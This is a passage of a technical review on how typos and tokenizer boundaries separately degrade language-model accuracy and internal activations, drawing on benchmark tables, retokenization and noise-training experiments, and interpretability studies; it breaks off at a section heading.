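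These experiments also needed a language model's full list of next-token probabilities, which limited them to models with public weights. They damaged only inputs, taken from news, encyclopedia articles, reviews and similar sources, and did not test how a reader handles a misspelled explanation written by a model. The token counts should carry over to a reader that uses one of these tokenizers, but its score depends on what it has to do with the explanation, which none of the experiments measured.

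## Is the damage done by the new token boundaries or by the misspelling?

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct keeps about 93 percent of its score when a tester splits the words of a question into unusual tokens without changing a letter. The same model loses much more of its score under heavy character noise. New token boundaries alone therefore seem to account for only a small part of the damage in a capable instruction-tuned model. They account for more of it in weaker models, and probably more in Turkish than in English.

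### Four conditions

A typo changes both a word's spelling and its token boundaries, and varying them independently gives four conditions. The grid below, which does not come from the literature, arranges experiments that researchers designed for other purposes.

| | Boundaries intact | Boundaries broken |
|---|---|---|
| Correct spelling | clean text (doctor) | retokenized text (doc, tor) |
| Wrong spelling | one-token misspelling (teh) | ordinary typo (doc, t, r, o) |

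Four scores from the same model would be enough to divide up the damage:

- boundary effect = clean − retokenized
- spelling effect = clean − one-token misspelling
- typo effect = clean − ordinary typo
- interaction = typo effect − boundary effect − spelling effect

Suppose a model scores 80 on clean text, 76 on retokenized text, 75 with one-token misspellings and 60 with ordinary typos. Ordinary typos lower the score by 20 points, while new boundaries alone lower it by 4 and misspelling alone by 5. The other 11 points are the interaction between the two, which occurs only when a word is both misspelled and split into several tokens.

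A tester can produce clean, retokenized and misspelled versions of almost any text. But a misspelling is a single token only if the misspelled string is in the vocabulary, so the tester has to choose words that meet this condition. Altıntaş and colleagues note that a tokenizer built from web text is more likely to have a token for "teh" than one built from edited text. Strings enter a vocabulary because they are frequent, so a model with a token for "teh" has probably seen it often enough to learn that it means "the". Testing only such words makes misspelling look less harmful than it usually is.

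The other candidates are typos that produce a different real word, and they bias the result in the opposite direction. Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week. Both words are single tokens, yet the change made 6 of 14 models answer wrongly. But "weak" has its own meaning, so these errors don't measure the effect of a harmless misspelling. Both kinds of candidate also tend to be short, common words, so they leave out the names and technical terms that typos break up most.

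A tester can partly separate the two effects by giving the model both "doctor" and "doctro" as single-letter tokens. Each version then has six tokens with the same boundaries, so any difference in the score comes from the spelling. This works for every word, but it measures the effect of spelling only when words are already split into letters, so it doesn't show whether that effect depends on the token boundaries.

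### Correct spelling, broken boundaries

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested three instruction-tuned models, which are trained further on examples of requests and good responses, with clean and retokenized text on 20 benchmarks, including exam questions, trivia, school arithmetic and reading comprehension. For random tokenization, they picked one sequence at random, with equal probability, from all those that split the canonical tokens further. For character tokenization, they made each character its own token. The table gives the average share of the canonical score that each model kept.

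| Model | Random tokenization | Character tokenization |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The study's best-known figures, 93.4 and 90.8 percent, are for Qwen only. OLMo lost more than a quarter of its score under random tokenization.

The percentages also overstate how much performance the models kept, because part of a multiple-choice score comes from guessing. On MMLU, where guessing among four options gives 25 percent, OLMo fell from 59.5 to 30.4 percent under character tokenization. It kept 51 percent of its score but only 16 percent of its margin over guessing. The correction is smaller for Qwen, which kept 90 percent of its MMLU score and 84 percent of its margin.

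However, random tokenization is a severe test because it usually splits a word into more pieces than a typo does. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a vocabulary contained every string of letters, choosing uniformly among a word's possible tokenizations would be the same as tossing a coin at each position between letters to decide whether to split there. A six-letter word has five such positions, so it would become 3.5 tokens on average. Altıntaş and colleagues found that the typo "doctro" becomes two tokens (doct, ro) under the GPT-2 and GPT-4o tokenizers and three (do, ct, ro) under Llama 3.2's. Random tokenization also splits nearly all longer words, whereas 10 percent character noise damages fewer than half.

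Zheng and colleagues varied how finely text was split into tokens by using BPE-dropout, which skips each merge with a set probability, and found that scores fell as the token sequence grew longer. All three models kept more of their score on questions they answered in their own words than on multiple-choice questions. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this is because a model writes its own answer in ordinary tokens, which gives it clean text to continue from.

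New token boundaries can also improve a model's accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct identified what a piece of code does in 82.9 percent of cases when it received the text as single-character tokens, compared with 68.6 percent under canonical tokenization. Its accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5 to 70.2 percent when Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits in threes from the right, as people do, instead of from the left, as the tokenizer does. A test on code or arithmetic may therefore give a different result from a test on prose.

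### Why a model may take broken words for misspelled ones

How well a model tolerates broken token boundaries depends on how it was trained. Zheng and colleagues gave character-tokenized requests to base models, which have learned only to continue text. At most 32 percent of the words in the responses were among the 10,000 most common in English. One model wrote "I aam glade tio hear" in reply to a request for a recipe. Most of the improvement over base models came with supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of instruction tuning.

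To find out why, they fine-tuned a base Llama model with 1 billion parameters and removed one part of the training at a time. With the normal procedure, 79 percent of the words in its responses were common English words. Without the markers that separate the request from the response, the share fell to 7 percent.

Zheng and colleagues think base models understand words split into unusual tokens but take them for misspellings, and then continue in the same style. Two further tests support this. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B could repeat a retokenized word 91 and 92 percent of the time. They were also shown a real misspelling in its normal tokens and a correct word in unusual ones, and asked which was misspelled. They were right 48 and 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

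This result complicates the grid. If a model can't tell a broken word from a misspelled one, a boundary change may do some of its damage by looking like a spelling error.

### Retokenization and typos in the same model

Jain and colleagues tested three of the four conditions on one model, OLMo-2-7B. They compared its internal states for clean, retokenized and misspelled versions of programming tasks from HumanEval. At each of several layers they took the vector h for the last token of the prompt and subtracted the vector for the clean prompt:

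x = h(altered prompt) − h(clean prompt)

The average of x over many altered versions of a prompt shows whether they all shift the state in the same direction, and the variance shows how much the shifts differ. Jain and colleagues measured both at successive stages of pretraining. For retokenized prompts, both shrank considerably as training went on, though neither reached zero. For typos, the average shift also shrank without reaching zero. In the last layer, however, the average shift grew for both kinds of change. That layer only rescales the output of the one before it, so the growth doesn't mean that the model starts to process the versions differently there.

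In another experiment, they showed the instruction-tuned version of OLMo a retokenized passage, told it that an identical one would follow, and measured how hard the canonical version was to predict. The model's uncertainty fell from about 2.5 to 0.06 nats per token (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits), so almost all the information in the passage had survived the change of token boundaries.

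For each programming problem, Jain and colleagues made up to 151 versions of the prompt, had the instruction-tuned model write one program per version, and counted how many programs passed the benchmark's tests. The model wrote correct programs more often from misspelled prompts than from retokenized ones.

This seems odd at first because a typo changes both the token boundaries and the spelling. Jain and colleagues conclude that much of the effect of typos comes from the changed text itself, which leads the model to try more varied solutions. A simpler explanation is that retokenization was the stronger treatment. Each typo changed one letter in a chosen token, whereas retokenization could cut the token into many pieces, and the retokenized prompts were longer on average. Jain and colleagues also confined typos to the written description of the task. Retokenization, as they describe it,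 left only special tokens and formatting markers intact, so it apparently split the program code too. The comparison shows that thorough splitting can harm OLMo more than light misspelling, but it can't isolate the effect of spelling.

### Training on random splits

If new token boundaries do harm because a model has never seen them, training on them should remove the harm. Steger and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on questions about the letters in words, such as which of four words ends in "o". After training on canonical tokens, the model answered 94.0 percent of the questions correctly, but its accuracy fell by 29.8 points on uniformly drawn tokenizations of the same questions.

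They then trained it on randomly split text. The accuracy loss was 11.7 points when the training text had one extra split for every ten tokens, and 0.5 points when it had one for every two. Accuracy on canonical text stayed at about 95 percent.

The loss also depends on how tokens are split. An existing method, StochasTok, repeatedly cuts a token into two smaller ones. It can't turn "revolution" into "re", "vol" and "ution" if the vocabulary contains neither "revol" nor "volution", because it would need one of them as an intermediate step. Steger and colleagues therefore also sampled from all token sequences with a given number of splits. With one split for every ten tokens, sampling this way reduced the loss from 11.7 to 4.8 points.

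These questions are about spelling, so they probably exaggerate the effect of the new token boundaries. On six ordinary benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with ten solved examples in its prompt lost between 2 and 7 points under uniform tokenization, compared with nearly 14 on the letter questions. The difference in tasks explains a good part of the disagreement between Steger and colleagues, who call language models surprisingly brittle, and Zheng and colleagues, who call them surprisingly robust.

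Random splits also understate the worst-case effect of token boundaries. Steger and colleagues searched step by step through nearby token sequences and kept the one that most favoured a wrong answer. Although the text never changed, the canonically trained model's score fell from 94 to 6.1 percent. A model trained on uniform splits still scored 69.6 percent. The position of the boundaries therefore matters as well as their number. The boundaries that a typo produces are neither selected to mislead the model nor random.

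They pretrained two very small models, with 50 million parameters, one on canonical tokens and one on random splits, and tested both on TokSuite, the benchmark built by Altıntaş and colleagues. Training on split but correctly spelled words raised accuracy on keyboard errors from 29 to 41 percent, which suggests that part of the damage from typos comes from the boundaries.

The evidence is thin, though. The exact scores, 0.2927 and 0.4146, match 12 and 17 correct answers out of 41. Accuracy on contractions fell by more, from 59 to 41 percent, and overall accuracy fell from 37.5 to 36.2 percent.

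### The same typo under fourteen tokenizers

Altıntaş and colleagues held the text edits fixed and varied the tokenizer. They trained 14 models of about 1 billion parameters each, with the same architecture, the same mixture of texts in five languages, and the same starting vectors for any tokens that the vocabularies shared. They then tested the models on easy multiple-choice questions, such as the capital of France, and on versions that native speakers had altered. Their measure is the relative drop in accuracy:

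drop = (accuracy on clean questions − accuracy on altered questions) / accuracy on clean questions

A model that falls from 95 to 81 percent has a relative drop of 0.15. The table shows the results for English questions with six of the tokenizers.

| Tokenizer | Typos | Keyboard errors | Scanning errors | Deleted letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| TokenMonster | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
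| GPT-2 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Comma | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| ByT5 (bytes) | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Average of all 14 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

In English, the tokenizers that do well on typos don't tend to do well on keyboard errors, as they should if they made models robust to misspelling. Across the 14 models, the correlation between the two drops is about −0.3. Comma has the smallest drop for keyboard errors and one of the largest for typos, while TokenMonster has the opposite profile. The range of drops for typos, from 0.08 to 0.24, is therefore weak evidence of a large tokenizer effect.

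Chance probably explains much of the difference between tokenizers. The English part has 1,180 questions for 42 kinds of edit, about 28 each, so a single answer changes the score for one kind by three or four percentage points. Altıntaş and colleagues report that the differences they discuss exceed one standard deviation and that most are statistically significant. They also trained three models with the Llama tokenizer that differed only in their random starting values. The average drops for English noise were 0.09, 0.09 and 0.14, and the main results give 0.15 for one of the same models. Across all 14 tokenizers, the drop ranges from 0.10 to 0.19, which is not much wider than the range for the Llama tokenizer alone.

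The drops for typos and keyboard errors are much more strongly correlated in Turkish (0.88) than in Italian (0.34). Part of the correlation arises because both drops are relative to the same clean score, but that is also true in English. For Turkish keyboard errors, the drop ranges from 0.13 with the ByT5 and GPT-4o tokenizers to 0.34 with the multilingual model BLOOM's tokenizer.

Turkish builds long words by adding suffixes, so tokenizers differ more in how they split them. Multilingual BERT's tokenizer keeps both words of "gün sayısı" whole, and its model loses 0.32 under keyboard errors. Comma's tokenizer splits the phrase into six pieces even when it is spelled correctly, and its model loses only 0.15. A misspelling changes the split less when a word is already in pieces. But GPT-2's tokenizer splits the phrase just as finely and its model loses 0.29, so fine splitting alone isn't enough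 to keep the loss small.

### Capital letters

Deleting letters and changing capitals are both character edits, but they can affect tokens very differently. Cohen and colleagues attribute the large shifts in embedding space caused by missing letters to broken tokens. Changing case keeps the letters in the same order, so if it caused a much smaller shift, that might seem to show that spelling matters more than token boundaries.

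That inference is safe only if the tokenizer distinguishes capitals from lower-case letters. The uncased version of BERT lowercases text before splitting it, so "Doctor" and "doctor" produce identical input. A deleted letter would then always move the embedding more than a case change, because the case change never reaches the model. With a case-sensitive tokenizer, the result depends on whether the vocabulary contains the capitalized form, as Gemma 2's does for "hello".

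In the TokSuite results, accuracy dropped by an average of 0.14 on capitalized questions, about the same as with deleted letters, and by 0.07 on lower-case questions. With TokenMonster, which reduces words to lower-case tokens, accuracy on capitalized questions rose slightly. With XGLM's tokenizer it fell by 0.32, although the letters were the same. ByT5's drop was only 0.06, even though every letter that changes case becomes a different byte. Whether case changes appear more harmful than deletions can therefore depend on the tokenizer.

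### Reading letters, bytes or images

CANINE, ByT5 and PIXEL read characters, bytes and images of text, respectively, so they have no word-piece boundaries for a typo to break. Their drop in performance on text with typos therefore gives an idea of how much damage misspelling does by itself.

PIXEL's accuracy fell only 17 to 30 percent as much as BERT's, and CANINE's fell about two thirds as much as that of comparable subword encoders. The byte-level TokSuite model had an average drop of 0.14 for English noise, nearly the same as the 0.15 for all 14 models. By these figures, misspelling alone could account for anything from a sixth of the damage to nearly all of it.

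The results vary mainly because changing the input also changes other things, such as the architecture in PIXEL and CANINE. The byte-level TokSuite model has the same architecture as the others, but Altıntaş and colleagues trained each model on 100 billion tokens. Because a byte is a very short token, the byte-level model was trained on about 100 gigabytes of text, compared with 471 gigabytes for the model with Gemma 2's tokenizer. With more text, it might have learned to handle typos better.

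Newer byte-based models also have mixed results. The Byte Latent Transformer and Bolmo both read bytes but learn to group them into longer units. Under English noise, the 1-billion-parameter Byte Latent Transformer had a drop of 0.06. Bolmo, at the same size, had a drop of 0.23, larger than any TokSuite model's. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that learned grouping is itself a kind of tokenization and can fail on unfamiliar text in the same way.

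### If broken boundaries do so little, why do typos do so much?

Tao and colleagues found that replacing 10 percent of the letters left embedding models with 51 to 63 percent of their scores. Zheng and colleagues broke up words even more thoroughly, yet Qwen kept 93 percent of its score. At least three explanations could reconcile these results, and each has some evidence.

Accuracy is a coarse measure, because a model can shift a lot of probability between possible next words and still choose the right answer. The divergence that Tao and colleagues measured for language models captures these shifts. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which both groups tested, held up best of the three models in the accuracy tests, yet character noise changed its next-token probabilities more than it changed those of its base version.

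New token boundaries can't explain all of the damage. With 30 percent of the characters replaced, the same Qwen model classified movie reviews barely better than chance. Splitting every word into single letters, which changes the token boundaries throughout the text, lowered its score by only 9 percent on average. The benchmarks differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most of Qwen's loss under heavy character noise does not come from boundaries alone. At that noise level, most words contain a wrong letter, and some would be impossible for any reader to recover.

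Differences in training account for more of the contrast. The embedding models are much smaller than Qwen and have a different task. None of these experiments gave them retokenized text, so the effect of new token boundaries on them is unknown. Among the models that did receive it, the loss under random tokenization ranged from 7 to 27 percent. Training also changes how models with the same tokenizer respond to typos. Under English noise, the TokSuite model with Gemma 2's tokenizer dropped by 0.16, while Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which uses the same tokenizer but trained on 20 times as many tokens, dropped by 0.02.

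The remaining possibility is that the new boundaries and the misspelling interact. A model that receives "doc" and "tor" can join the pieces, because they still spell the word. If it receives "doc", "t", "r" and "o", it has to join the pieces and also correct the spelling. Each task may be easy alone but hard in combination, just as a person can read a word with gaps between the letters, or with two letters swapped, more easily than a word with both. Two findings fit this idea. Llama could not tell broken words from misspelled ones, which suggests that it handles both problems in a similar way, and the small model coped better with keyboard errors after training on split words.

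But neither result measures the interaction between token boundaries and misspelling. Jain and colleagues came closest, but they tested no misspellings that stayed a single token and did not match the amount of splitting. An experiment on Qwen could put one wrong letter in each word, split the correctly spelled words into as many tokens as their misspelled versions, and compare the losses. If typos still did much more harm, the wrong letters would be responsible, either directly or because they make split words harder for the model to reassemble.

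## If models can read through typos, does the artifact still matter?

One objection to reporting character-level noise separately is that capable models answer misspelled questions correctly, so the number of tokens a typo changes may not matter in practice. Small embedding models performed much worse under character noise, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept most of its accuracy when testers broke up correctly spelled words. If the losses keep shrinking as models improve, the tokenizer artifact will be limited to older systems, even if testing methods stay the same.

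Large models' final answers mostly hold up when the text is lightly misspelled, though typos degrade them more than the objection implies. The artifact still matters for measurements taken inside a model at positions near a typo.

### Scrambled arithmetic problems

The best evidence for the objection comes from Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*. They corrupted the text of GSM8K's school arithmetic problems and gave them to versions of DeepSeek, Qwen3 and Llama 3. They edited only words of three or more letters and left the numbers unchanged. In one test they shuffled all the letters of a word. In the other they made four errors in each chosen word (a deletion, a substitution, a swap and an insertion), which is far more than a normal typo. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

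| Model | Clean | Typos in 30% of words | Typos in all words | 30% of words scrambled | All words scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 74.8 | 16.0 | 91.9 | 90.4 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3 | 69.0 | 11.9 | 87.5 | 82.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6 | 62.5 | 6.9 | 79.8 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1 | 48.2 | 1.1 | 71.6 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.0 | 17.2 | 0.6 | 26.5 | 0.8 |

DeepSeek-Reasoner lost only four points when every eligible word was scrambled, although most people would struggle to read such text. Scrambling breaks words into fragments at least as thoroughly as typos do, but it keeps all the letters, whereas deletions and substitutions remove some. Zhuo and colleagues think this is why typos did so much more harm. For this model, the strongest in the study, most of the damage seems to come from missing information, which would hinder any reader, and little from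 broken tokens. Broken tokens also seem to have done little harm to Qwen3-30B, which still solved 91.4 percent of the problems when every character of the correctly spelled text was its own token.

GSM8K has been public since 2021, so a model may recognize a problem from its numbers and a few legible words. Scores on new problems could be lower.

The study also contains a clear tokenizer artifact. When Zhuo and colleagues inserted the letter A once after every character, accuracy fell to 3.2 percent, well below the result with two As, even though two As add more noise. With single As, the tokenizer often merged the inserted letter with its neighbours into one token, which hid the original letters. When Zhuo and colleagues made every character its own token, the anomaly disappeared. The text was the same, so only the tokens can explain the difference.

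### Does the model correct the text first?

Zhuo and colleagues tested whether Qwen3-30B handles a garbled problem as a person might, by writing out a clean version and then solving it. They had the same model sort its own responses by whether they contained a correct rewrite, a faulty one or none. With typos in 30 percent of the words, 67 percent of the responses contained a correct rewrite, 30 percent a faulty one and 3 percent none. The model solved 70 percent of the problems it had rewritten correctly and 4 percent of those it had rewritten wrongly.

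Rewriting seems less essential than that suggests, because an instruction not to rewrite lowered accuracy only from 48.2 to 47.6 percent. The instruction lowered accuracy more with scrambled words, from 51.3 to 43.1 percent when 70 percent of the words were scrambled. If the model followed the instruction, it must do most of its repair before it writes anything. A correct rewrite would then mainly show that the model had already recognized the words.

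### Typos in tests from 2026

Newer models still lose accuracy. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed one character in every tenth word of four benchmarks. The average accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 90.8 to 81.5 percent with neighbouring-key typos and to 85.8 percent with swapped letters. With its reasoning mode on, accuracy fell from 90.5 to 75.8 percent with the typos and to 81.8 percent with the swaps.

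The averages are consistent with 100 questions per benchmark, so under keyboard typos the reasoning mode produced 23 more wrong answers out of 400. That is too few to be confident that reasoning makes typos worse, but reasoning didn't remove the problem. GPT-5.4 is no longer among the strongest models, and these results don't show how its successors would do.

Part of the loss comes from swaps that change the problem itself, not from tokenization. On GSM8K, four smaller models failed 77 percent of the problems they had previously solved when a swap hit a number, and 33 percent when it didn't. A swap can turn 48 into 84, which changes the problem and its answer. No reader could recover the original from the text, so a tester shouldn't count this as poor robustness. Zhuo and colleagues left numbers intact, which may be one reason their best models did so well under much heavier noise. But altered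 numbers can't explain all of the loss, because Qwen3.5-9B also fell from 89 to about 72 percent on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to broken tokens, but their control experiment only weakly supports this. They compared misspelled problems with correctly spelled ones padded to the same number of tokens. Llama-3.1-8B scored 69.4 percent on clean problems, 66.2 percent on padded ones and 64.2 percent on those with keyboard typos. The last two scores differ by ten answers out of 500. With swapped letters, the model scored 68.2 percent, higher than with padding. In the main results, swaps at the same rate lowered its score from 69.8 to 42.0 percent, so the control experiment reproduced little of the damage it was meant to explain.

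In another test, with 100 questions per benchmark, scanning errors broke up more tokens than swapped letters did. But Llama-3.3-70B solved 91 to 93 percent of the arithmetic problems with scanning errors and only 79 percent after swaps, against 95 percent on clean text. Zhu and colleagues suggest that scanning errors produce fragments the model has seen before, but swapped digits could equally explain the difference.

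Other recent tests found smaller or less regular effects. In *LANTERN* (2026), accuracy fell steadily on MMLU exam questions as typos increased, but showed no clear trend on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 41.8 percent on clean text and between 37.4 and 42.6 percent with various typing errors. The effect of typos on the final answer evidently depends on the task as well as the model.

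### How a model puts a word back together

*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of three instruction-tuned models to find out how they process words split into single characters. The test used correctly spelled multiple-choice questions with every character as its own token, so it concerns broken token boundaries and applies to typos only indirectly.

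A language model processes text in layers, each of which computes a new vector, called an activation or hidden state, for every token. It does this partly through attention, which brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens. If a model rebuilds "doctor" from six single-letter tokens, the vector for one of those letters should, at some layer, resemble the vector for the whole word.

Yang and colleagues therefore took the activation at each letter and scored it against every entry in the model's lookup table of token vectors. They kept the five best matches and counted a word's original token as recovered if it appeared on any of these lists. The recovery score of a layer is

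R = |T ∩ P| / |T|

where T is the set of different tokens in the canonical tokenization and P is the set of all tokens on the lists for that layer. A stricter count, which used only the lists from a word's own letters, gave slightly lower scores but the same pattern.

| Model | Highest recovery score | Accuracy lost with character tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96 to 97% | 4 to 8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51 to 55% | 2 to 9 points |
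| Llama-3.2-3B | 56 to 71% | 31 to 36 points |

The ranges cover four benchmarks. The highest word-recovery score is a poor guide to robustness across model families, since Qwen recovered fewer words than Llama but lost far less accuracy. How early in its layers a model recovers words seems to matter more. Gemma recovered most words in its early layers, while Llama recovered about a quarter early and most of the rest only in its middle and late layers. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, larger models recovered more words early and lost less accuracy.

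A word's presence in the activations doesn't prove that the model uses it. To test this, Yang and colleagues subtracted the word from the activation h at each of its letters:

h ← h − ⟨h, w⟩ w

Here w is the vector that the model uses to output the word's token, and ⟨h, w⟩ is the inner product of h and w. If w has length 1, the subtraction removes exactly the part of h that points along w. They repeated the subtraction in every layer from a chosen starting point to the last.

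Accuracy dropped sharply when the removal started in the early layers and hardly at all when it started late. By the late layers, the model had apparently already used the word's identity to interpret the rest of the question. In Llama, removing just the small share of words it had recovered early caused a large drop. A useful control would be to remove an unrelated word's direction, which would show how much of the drop comes from disturbing the activations in general.

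In the last experiment, Yang and colleagues tested how the letters combine by blocking attention among the letters of each word and leaving all other attention unchanged. Blocking this attention from the early layers onwards lowered accuracy substantially, and much more than blocking it only in later layers. Blocking it in just the first five layers also lowered the recovery score.

The effect can be quite specific. In one example, a model received "What is the capital of France?" letter by letter and gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9998. With attention blocked among the letters of "France", that probability fell to 0.18, only slightly above those of "Rome" and "Berlin". The model still favored cities but had lost most of the information about which country the question named.

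There is some evidence of a similar process with real typos. When Zhu and colleagues weakened attention to tokens with unusual activations, accuracy on arithmetic problems fell by up to 31 points. They conclude that the models need the fragments of a misspelled word to work out the intended word, so the fragments can't simply be filtered out as noise.

### What a typo does to nearby activations

Models take several layers to repair a misspelled word, so a measurement in an early layer may come before the repair is complete. The result also depends on which token is measured. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) replaced letters with their keyboard neighbours in 100 prompts of 100 to 300 words. They compared the activations for the clean and misspelled prompts at four depths in each of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B.

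At the misspelled token, the activation turned by 43 to 56 degrees on average, while its length stayed about the same. By comparison, activations for two different prompts were only 34.6 degrees apart on average at the end of the user's message, where David and colleagues took their baseline. In Llama, the effect fell below 15 percent of its original size, or roughly 6 to 8 degrees, within about ten tokens and then kept declining slowly. The other two models showed a similar pattern.

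David and colleagues chose typos that left the number of tokens in the word unchanged. The rotation therefore shows the effect of giving the model a different token, and re-segmentation can't explain it. The experiment didn't test typos that split a word into several pieces, which might have a larger or smaller effect at that point.

The angle between the clean and misspelled activations at the misspelled token showed no consistent trend with depth, and even near the last layer the activation had not returned to its clean direction. This is compatible with word recovery, since a vector can contain a recognizable trace of the right word and still point well away from the clean one. But the tokenizer artifact can still affect measurements at that token, even in deep layers.

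The decay over the next ten tokens could mean that the model repairs the typo, but it may also be that any one word in a prompt of 100 words or more has little influence on the activations ten tokens later. Replacing the word with an unrelated one would help to separate these explanations. If the effect of the replacement faded just as quickly, the decay would be weak evidence of repair.

Classifiers that read activations at a single position lose accuracy under ordinary typos, even when the model's own response is unaffected.

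The text of a response can also change while its main point stays the same. David and colleagues had another model compare 594 pairs of responses to clean and misspelled prompts. It rated the interpretation of the request as the same in 94.6 percent of pairs, but the substance of the response as the same in only 76.6 percent. Many of the differences came from prompts with very heavy noise. In a milder example, Llama was asked about the capital of "Crance", noted that the user probably meant France, and answered Paris. A test that checks for "Paris" would detect no damage, even though a word-for-word comparison with the response to the clean prompt would show a large difference.

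### Training on misspelled text

If training could teach models to treat typos like clean text, testers might no longer need to separate the two kinds of noise. In *Continual Pre-training on Character-level Noisy Texts*, Kojima, Matsuo and Iwasawa (2025) further trained five existing models on about 64 million tokens of web text. Roughly half the documents were clean, and in the rest a random share of the words had a letter inserted, deleted, replaced or swapped. Each model was trained to predict the next clean word after noisy text with the same probabilities that its original version gave after clean text. The training excluded misspelled words as targets so that the models wouldn't learn to write typos.

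The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost on movie-review sentiment when half the words were misspelled.

| Model | Loss before training | Loss after training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 11.7 | 9.4 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 11.0 | 8.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.7 | 1.6 |

Training reduced the loss in every model but did not eliminate it in any. Results were similar with misspellings collected from real people. On news classification, Llama-3-8B's loss fell from 5.7 to 3.1 points and GPT2-XL's from 18.1 to 14.8. The benefit varied with the task, as did the gains Tao and colleagues measured after noise training. Kojima and colleagues observe that larger models tend to improve less because they start with smaller losses, possibly from having learned common typos from the web. This supports the objection as it applies to classification accuracy.

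They also tried training on clean text with random token splits, and Llama's accuracy on clean news articles fell from 83.3 to 1.1 percent. This is weak evidence against the method, since ordinary training on clean text also lowered the model's accuracy by 14 points in the same setup. Steger and colleagues had much better results with random splits.

Correcting the text before the model reads it isn't reliable either. Zhu and colleagues found that a spell-checker recovered some of the accuracy lost to keyboard typos but lowered accuracy further after letter swaps, when it often chose the wrong word. When Llama-3.1-8B corrected its own prompts, its accuracy on yes/no questions about a passage fell from 73 to 13 percent, because it rewrote parts of the passage that the questions depended on.

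Developers still train models to handle misspellings. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on an Arabic-centric model, describes fine-tuning data that includes 6,000 questions with alterations such as misspellings, run-together words and mixed dialects. In Arabic, a missing dot can change a word's meaning, so a model that reads through every typo without asking would sometimes answer the wrong question. The developers therefore want the model to answer when it can recover the intended question and to ask when it can't. They also built a set of 10,000 ambiguous misspellings for cases where the model should ask, but left it out of the final training.

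### Which measurements the objection covers

The objection is strongest when a large model writes its own answer to a text with few typos and enough context to recover the missing letters. If the test scores only whether that answer is correct, the tokenizer's effect will often be small. Even then, a tester has to check numbers, codes and unfamiliar names separately, because one character in them can carry information that appears nowhere else in the text.

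The objection that models can read through typos doesn't apply to activations at or just after a typo, however accurate the model's final answers are. It also doesn't apply to small embedding models, which can't write out a correction, or to next-token probabilities, which can shift without changing the final answer.

Measuring further from the typo helps only if there is enough clean text in between. At a character noise rate of 0.1, which damages about 37 percent of English words, the last damaged word is on average the second or third word from the end of the text. Tao and colleagues measured next-token probabilities at the end of the text, so their models usually had far fewer than ten clean tokens in which the effect could fade.

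## Can the score itself be distorted by a change in tokenization?

In GPT-2, replacing 30 percent of a text's characters does more damage than replacing 30 percent of its tokens by one common score, and less by another. One of these scores is an average over tokens, and a misspelled text has more tokens than a clean one. Scores that compare clean and noisy texts position by position have a related problem, because the tokens in the two texts no longer line up.

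### Two scores, two rankings

In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied six kinds of noise to 300 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They replaced characters with random ones or with neighbouring keys, replaced words with random words or synonyms, replaced tokens with random tokens from the vocabulary, and shuffled the tokens within one stretch of the text. They tested four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models. All six are old or small, but the scores are calculated the same way for any model.

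Output divergence is the edit distance between the model's continuations of the clean and noisy text, divided by the length of the longer continuation. Loss per token measures how badly the model predicts each token. The table gives both scores for the smallest GPT-2, whose loss on clean text was 3.92.

| Noise | Divergence at 5% | at 30% | at 50% | Loss per token at 5% | at 30% | at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
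| Random characters | 0.544 | 0.883 | 0.932 | 6.10 | 7.21 | 6.73 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.514 | 0.796 | 0.852 | 5.91 | 7.19 | 6.96 |
| Random tokens | 0.179 | 0.577 | 0.669 | 4.81 | 8.57 | 10.24 |
| Random words | 0.205 | 0.569 | 0.661 | 4.67 | 7.38 | 8.56 |
| Synonyms | 0.130 | 0.421 | 0.543 | 4.21 | 5.43 | 6.07 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.111 | 0.387 | 0.507 | 4.37 | 6.02 | 6.93 |

At a rate of 5 percent, random characters score worse than random tokens on both divergence and loss. At 30 percent, their divergence is still higher (0.883 against 0.577), but their loss is lower (7.21 against 8.57). Loss then falls for both random characters and keyboard typos as the rate increases from 30 to 50 percent. This drop is unlikely to mean that GPT-2 handles a text better when half of its characters are wrong.

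Character noise at 30 percent also damages far more than 30 percent of the words, which helps explain the high divergence but makes the lower loss more puzzling.

### How a total can rise while its average falls

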